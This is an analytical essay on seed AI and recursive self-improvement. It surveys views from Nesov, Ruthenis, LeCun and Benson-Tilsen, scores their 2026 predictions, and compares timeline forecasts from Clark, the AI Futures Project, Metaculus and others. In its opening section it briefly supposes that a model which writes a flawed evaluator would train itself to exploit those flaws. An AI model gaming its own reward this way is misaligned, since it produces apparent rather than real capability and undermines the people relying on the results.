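One way would be for models to train themselves. Suppose a model that handles a company's accounts keeps misreading one kind of invoice. It could collect practice cases, write an evaluator that checks the totals, make thousands of attempts, and train a copy of itself on the successful ones. The copy would read those invoices correctly, so the company would get much of what continual learning provides. Researchers already run this process by hand to improve models at particular tasks. Nesov suggests that developers could use the same kind of training to teach models to run it themselves.

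TTT-Discover already does part of this, but people still supply the problem and the evaluator. The evaluator is the difficult part. A program can easily check an invoice, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises a good research question. If a model wrote a poor evaluator, it would train itself to exploit its flaws.

In *Sparks of RSI?*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion, Nesov thinks notes and better harnesses can't by themselves make a model good at chess or fluent in a branch of mathematics it never trained on. He takes models' solutions to open problems as a sign that training with evaluators can build deep skills, though many people had thought it only brought out abilities the model already had. He argues that the most plausible near-term path to recursive self-improvement is to automate routine AI research, including this kind of training. Another participant disagrees about the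 path and calls the lack of real continual learning the clear limiting factor.

Nesov's view will be hard to test soon. He says that to find out whether an obstacle is real, the field would first have to run out of room to scale up, which he expects in the 2030s, and then spend a few years trying to get around the obstacle. He also still puts a good deal of his probability on breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe, rather than relying on scale alone.

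### Does a slow seed AI already exist?

A reader replying to Nesov's comments on the missing faculties suggested that a seed AI may already exist but improve very little for the time and money it takes. Superintelligence would then be "a certain budget away" rather than a certain number of years away.

Today's systems could already be seed AIs, because the definition sets no minimum speed, but this is hard to confirm. Suppose a system improves itself by 1% in its first round, and each later gain is 1.05 times as large as the one before. Its growth will eventually become explosive. If each gain is instead 0.95 times the previous one, the system levels off about 22% above its starting point. After five rounds, the first system has improved by about 6% and the second by about 5%. No existing test of AI research ability could reliably detect that difference.

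People are also still involved in all of Anthropic's research, so the system that now improves itself is the company and its model together. A cleaner test would be to hold the human contribution constant for a year and see whether the gains continued. Even if they did, a larger budget would bring superintelligence closer only if the missing parts are things money can buy, such as chips and training runs, whereas Benson-Tilsen thinks the missing part is an idea.

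### Ruthenis and LeCun

Thane Ruthenis, another writer on LessWrong, wrote in early 2025 that he expected none of the known ways of improving language models to lead to general intelligence. He thought training with evaluators would make models reliable at fixed kinds of task, but would not generalise much beyond work that is easy to check. Each increase in the length of task they could handle would need more computing power than the last. He still expected somebody to find the few missing insights within about 5 to 15 years.

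He argued that if models had any seed of real autonomy, AutoGPT, a crude harness from early 2023, would have brought it out. This is one of his weaker arguments, because the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled a fixed model's success rate by improving only the harness. A poor result in a crude harness is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do, and even weaker evidence of what its successors can do.

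Ruthenis later compared language models to sleepwalkers. He thinks they respond to a blend of similar problems from their training instead of the problem in front of them, which would explain why they fall for simple trick riddles while solving much harder ones. He gave a 5% chance that models are already generally intelligent and a 10% chance that they will suddenly become so. He gave another 5% chance that they will never be generally intelligent but can still automate their own improvement and end up with strange and formidable abilities. He gave the remaining 80% to models neither becoming generally intelligent nor automating their own improvement.

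Ruthenis also made an unusually bold forecast about mathematics. People can keep only a few ideas in mind at once and know only a small part of the literature, so on a hard problem they often have to invent a concept that makes it manageable. A model can recall an obscure theorem that fits and keep track of far more detail. He therefore thought that models might come to do in hours what takes a mathematician a decade, without ever inventing an important idea.

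Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, takes a firmer position. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text contains too little of what people and animals know about the physical world. He thinks a machine has to learn how the world behaves by observing it, for example through video, and use that knowledge to predict the results of its actions and to plan. Success in mathematics is only weak evidence against his view, because mathematicians can do nearly all their work in symbols. It would be much stronger evidence if robots controlled by a language model quickly learned unfamiliar household jobs.

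### The predictions and the results of 2026

| Who | Prediction | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen | Models won't originate many concepts that mathematicians find interesting | Apparently holds, though nobody has counted |
| Benson-Tilsen | Models won't do insightful science on their own | In serious doubt for mathematics; mostly holds elsewhere |
| Benson-Tilsen | No model will match those of 2025 with 300 times less data | BabyLM's models are still far short of this |
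| Demski | Within two years, programming and mathematics with AI will mostly just work | Largely true, ahead of time |
| Demski | Models will become more creative | True for connecting existing ideas; unclear for new concepts |
| Ruthenis | Training with evaluators won't generalise far beyond easily checked work | Fits the evidence so far, which is thin |
| Ruthenis | Models could automate formal mathematics without general intelligence | Much closer to automation; both sides can claim the result |

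The strongest sceptical claim, that language models only repeat what people have written, is now plainly false. Litt's change of mind is informative because he knew the subject and had been publicly sceptical. In July 2025, after models reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, he listed obstacles to autonomous research, including long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He noted that Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. By February 2026, before most of the year's important results had appeared, he expected to lose a bet against AI on which he had given 3:1 odds, and he admitted that he had misjudged even the existing models.

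Another sceptic, commenting on the Benson-Tilsen dialogue, thought the models were worst at carrying out plans, since Claude had run a small vending-machine business badly and struggled with the children's game Pokémon. He said he would change his mind if models could do realistic software tasks that take people 8 to 16 hours. METR estimates that Claude Mythos Preview can do tasks that take people at least 16 hours, which arguably meets his condition. However, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, and the estimate is for a success rate of only 50%.

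Benson-Tilsen's prediction about concepts has held up better. He made it before the discoveries of 2026, so he didn't invent it to explain them away. When a reader asked whether the first solved Erdős problems had changed his mind, he replied that proving something new is a much broader category than coming up with a concept mathematicians find interesting. He said he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began building theories on many concepts taken from the models' reasoning. But he added that even this might not need much general intelligence, which weakens the only test he had left.

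His claim about insightful science has held up less well. He said in the same reply that he tried to avoid predicting whether AI can "do math research" because the category is too vague, but "do insightful science on its own" is hardly more precise. Somebody who heard that prediction in 2025 would probably not have expected a model, without human help and using less than $1,500 of computing, to disprove a conjecture that Erdős made at 18.

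The results also weaken his argument about timing. Part of his evidence that important ideas were missing was that models did poorly on new problems, and they now do much better. His other reasons, the models' need for data and their uneven abilities, still apply. Ruthenis's explanation of the successes in mathematics also remains possible, since a model could have produced most of the 2026 results by combining known methods better than anyone else.

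METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before supports Demski's argument that AI can speed up research without much creativity. But Benson-Tilsen had said he wasn't predicting how fast the companies could do what they were already doing. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and the missing ideas, if there are any, may be unrelated to those tasks. A better test of Benson-Tilsen's view would be whether AI starts to produce new ideas about how to learn from less data or keep learning after release, since those ideas would also supply two of the ingredients he thinks are missing.

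## When do forecasters expect it?

Hardly anyone now forecasts a date for seed AI by name. Forecasters give dates for related events, such as an AI that trains its own successor or one that can do most office jobs. Each event meets only part of the definition of seed AI, so these dates are indirect evidence of when one might arrive.

In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gave a chance of about 60% that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without people by the end of 2028, which is close to the older sense of seed AI. OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028 is a target rather than a forecast, though the company announced its research intern in the month it had aimed for. A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others is more cautious. Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable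 in the coming years, says study* reports the paper's finding that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when an automated coder will arrive, which it now defines as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Its three forecasters are Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median, the date by which he thinks such an AI is 50% likely to exist, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in August, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

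Other forecasts are about AI's general ability. Scott Alexander gave his in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. In its July 2026 list, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, had about 1,800 forecasters on one such question and 1,900 on another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records).

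| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Part of the definition it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | A model trains its own successor without people | 30% for 2027; about 60% by the end of 2028 | Self-improvement and human help |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 | Discovery in AI research, and much of the human help |
| Hinton, Bengio and others | AI automates research projects that take months | Possibly by mid-2028 | Discovery |
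| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 in April 2026 | One part of human help |
| Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030; 80% by January 2035 | One part of human help |
| Demski | Intelligence explosion | About 30% before 2030 | Self-improvement |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | Adaptability, loosely |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | Adaptability |
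| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027; 50% by 2034; 75% by 2045 | Adaptability |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 | Adaptability and some discovery |
| Benson-Tilsen | General intelligence | Under 4% by 2030 from the companies' current research; median around 2075 | Adaptability, discovery and self-improvement |

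Benson-Tilsen's event fits the definition best. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he described an AI that figures out how to figure things out, then uses what it learns to change the world on a large scale. None of the events in the table limits the data, computing power or money the AI can use, and neither do the companies' thresholds.

Most of these forecasts also predate the results of autumn 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May, even before the unit distance result. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody slows AI down on purpose, so someone who shares its view of the technology but expects governments to step in would give later dates.

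### Extrapolating time horizons

The simplest method is to extend METR's trend in time horizons until it reaches a task length that seems long enough. Suppose Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was exactly 16 hours in April 2026, and AI research becomes automated once the horizon reaches a working year of 2,000 hours. That is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AI research would become automated in August 2028.

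Both assumptions are open to dispute. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) puts the doubling time at about four months since mid-2024 and seven months before that. METR's estimate in January was about three months. The table repeats the calculation with each of these doubling times and with other required horizons.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
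|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | February 2027 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | January 2028 | August 2028 | May 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | November 2028 | September 2029 | April 2032 |

The dates in the table span more than five years, although all are calculated from the same measurement. According to Clark, Ajeya Cotra thought it reasonable to expect a horizon of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. To reach that from 16 hours in April, the horizon would have to double every three months.

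Requiring a higher success rate would also delay the date. If the horizon at 80% success stays about a tenth of the horizon at 50%, as it was for Opus 4.5, requiring 80% adds another 3.4 doublings, or nearly 14 months at the four-month rate. Wiblin adds that METR times people who have never seen the code. He thinks an employee who knows it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time, and allowing for that would delay the date by about another year.

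Some forecasters expect the doublings to get faster. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a working year in January 2028 instead of August. All later doublings, however many there are, would happen before August 2029, so the choice of required horizon would hardly affect the forecast. The AI Futures Project considers the disagreement about whether doublings speed up a serious weakness of the method, along with the difficulty of saying which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

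### Measuring the speed-up of research

For these reasons, the AI Futures Project now gives the most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift will be 2 in August 2026, that uplift minus 1 will double every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

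The required level is less uncertain here than with time horizons, but nobody knows the present level well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study. The study probably underestimated the benefit, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. The doubling time also comes partly from staff surveys, so it will be too short if employees exaggerate more as they get more excited about the models.

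The group's third method uses the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. They admit that revenue also depends on other things, such as how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the inputs for every method. They acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing his inputs for it.

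Clark relied less on any single curve and combined many tests of the separate tasks in AI research. In one, a model has to train a smaller model to do better on a benchmark. By April, the best systems scored 25% to 28% on that test, compared with 51% for versions trained by the companies' own researchers. Like his company, he thinks most progress comes from engineering, and he thinks AI can already automate much of it. But research also needs some creativity, and he had not yet seen AI show creativity that changed the field, so he does not expect the whole process to be automatic in 2027.

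### Surveys

A survey can draw on more kinds of expertise than any one model, but the answers are hard to interpret. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median chance of 80% that AI meeting the demanding definition will exist before 2100. Their median year of 2050 assumes that it will. The chance of such AI by 2050 is therefore about half of 80%, or roughly 40%, which puts the experts' overall median later than 2050.

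Forecasts also depend on who makes them. People who join a website to forecast AI have probably thought about it more than most researchers have, but they may have joined because they expect it soon. Superforecasters have good records on questions that resolve within a year or two, but this is limited evidence that they can forecast an unprecedented event several decades ahead.

### A broad prior over missing insights

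Benson-Tilsen's method is based on the number of missing ideas rather than on a trend. He suggested using a mixture of Erlang distributions, which describe the wait for a given number of random events. Suppose researchers find one necessary insight every ten years on average. The chance of finding all the missing insights within ten years is 63% if one is missing, 8% if three are missing, and less than 0.1% if six are missing. Someone who considers these three cases equally likely should put the chance of finding all the missing insights at 24% within ten years and 75% within fifty.

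The distribution would then have to be stretched or squeezed according to how many people do original research. If AI doubled the rate of insights, for example, the 24% would become 40%. Benson-Tilsen did not do this calculation. In 2023 he guessed a 3% to 10% chance within 10 to 15 years and a further 40% to 45% over the following 45 years. He warned that he had almost no idea how much more understanding was needed.

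This method makes the forecaster's ignorance explicit, but the answer depends almost entirely on the assumed number of insights, for which there is no data. There is plenty of data for trends, but it may measure the wrong thing.

### The record

Yudkowsky once forecast seed AI by name. A reply posted to the Extropians mailing list on 25 March 1999 quotes him as saying, "The most realistic estimate for a seed AI transcendence is 2020". The most optimistic date for his own project, Elisson, was 2006. "Transcendence" seems to mean that the seed would already have grown far beyond human ability, so the seed would have had to exist before 2020.

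Yudkowsky gave the date while arguing for haste. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015 and put humanity's chance of surviving at no more than 30%. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* quotes the passage at greater length. When somebody asked that September where his figure of 2020 came from, he explained that its label, CRNS, stood for "Current Rate No Singularity". In October, *The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999) described a test of a self-understanding AI in July 2007, but he presented that as a hope.

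In 2020 no AI could do the work of an AI researcher, let alone do it better. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 had also failed.

The recent forecast *AI 2027* has so far proved somewhat early. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project judged that AI was progressing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, Kokotajlo calculated, it would arrive in early 2028. The group thought it had been right about the automation of coding in early 2026 but wrong to expect China to merge its AI projects by the middle of that year. Lifland also thinks his old median of 2030 for a milestone slightly stronger than the automated coder now looks better than the December 2028 date from the group's earlier model.

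Other forecasts proved too late, sometimes within weeks. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, he wrote that they were transforming his profession. Wiblin said in July 2026 that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected hadn't happened yet, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Christiano wrote in March that AI was around the 90th percentile of his forecasts from 2019 and 2021, presumably meaning that he had given it only about a 10% chance of coming this far.

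The forecasts that gave too early a date were about machines that could do everything, while those that gave too late a date were mostly about particular skills such as programming and mathematics. An expert who was too pessimistic about a mathematics benchmark may therefore still be right about when general intelligence will arrive.

### Different definitions or different beliefs?

Metaculus gives some idea of how much definitions matter, because similar numbers of its forecasters answered questions about a weaker and a stronger kind of general AI. Their dates for the two are about four years apart. Kokotajlo's milestones are closer together. In August, a reader noted that his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was less than two and a half years away, which is within about a year of his date for an automated coder.

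Definitions matter more in forecasts of slower progress. Alexander's median forecast for AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs is 2034, but he gives only even odds that it will surpass the top geniuses in most fields within another four years. He also gives even odds that it will take less than ten years for AI to do half of those jobs in practice.

Even so, different definitions can't explain most of the spread in forecasts. Clark and Benson-Tilsen both describe AI that could carry on AI research without people, yet Clark gives it about 60% by the end of 2028 and Benson-Tilsen gives it under 4% by 2030. Benson-Tilsen's event is harder to reach, since a model might train a successor by known methods without having a new idea. But he also thinks the necessary ideas are missing, while Clark thinks engineering might be enough. The 18-year gap between the forecasts from Metaculus's stronger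 question and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts probably also comes mostly from different beliefs, because both definitions are demanding.

Wiblin lists four main disagreements, and only one of them, how broad an AI's skills must be before it can improve itself without people, is partly about definitions. The others are whether current models lack crucial abilities, whether training on checkable tasks improves other skills, and whether a shortage of computing power would hold automated research back. He thinks these disagreements separate people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from those who expect it in 15 to 25 years. He considers fully automated AI research plausible in 2028 but sees a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s. He expects that by about 2030 AI will use such a large share of the world's chips that training runs can't keep growing at the present rate.

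Forecasters can disagree by years even when they share a definition, a model and an office. On the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland attributes most of his disagreement with Kokotajlo about when the automated coder will arrive to intuition about how far progress in coding agents will go. After that milestone, their biggest difference is how quickly each expects AI's research taste to improve. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, superintelligence arrives 1 year after the automated coder. Changing only the rate of improvement in research taste to Lifland's value extends that to 1.75 years. Their medians had not moved closer together by August 2026, which Lifland called somewhat concerning.

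Clark's forecast should provide one of the earlier tests. If no model has trained its own successor by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has a fundamental deficiency that requires human invention to overcome. That would bring him much closer to Benson-Tilsen's current view.
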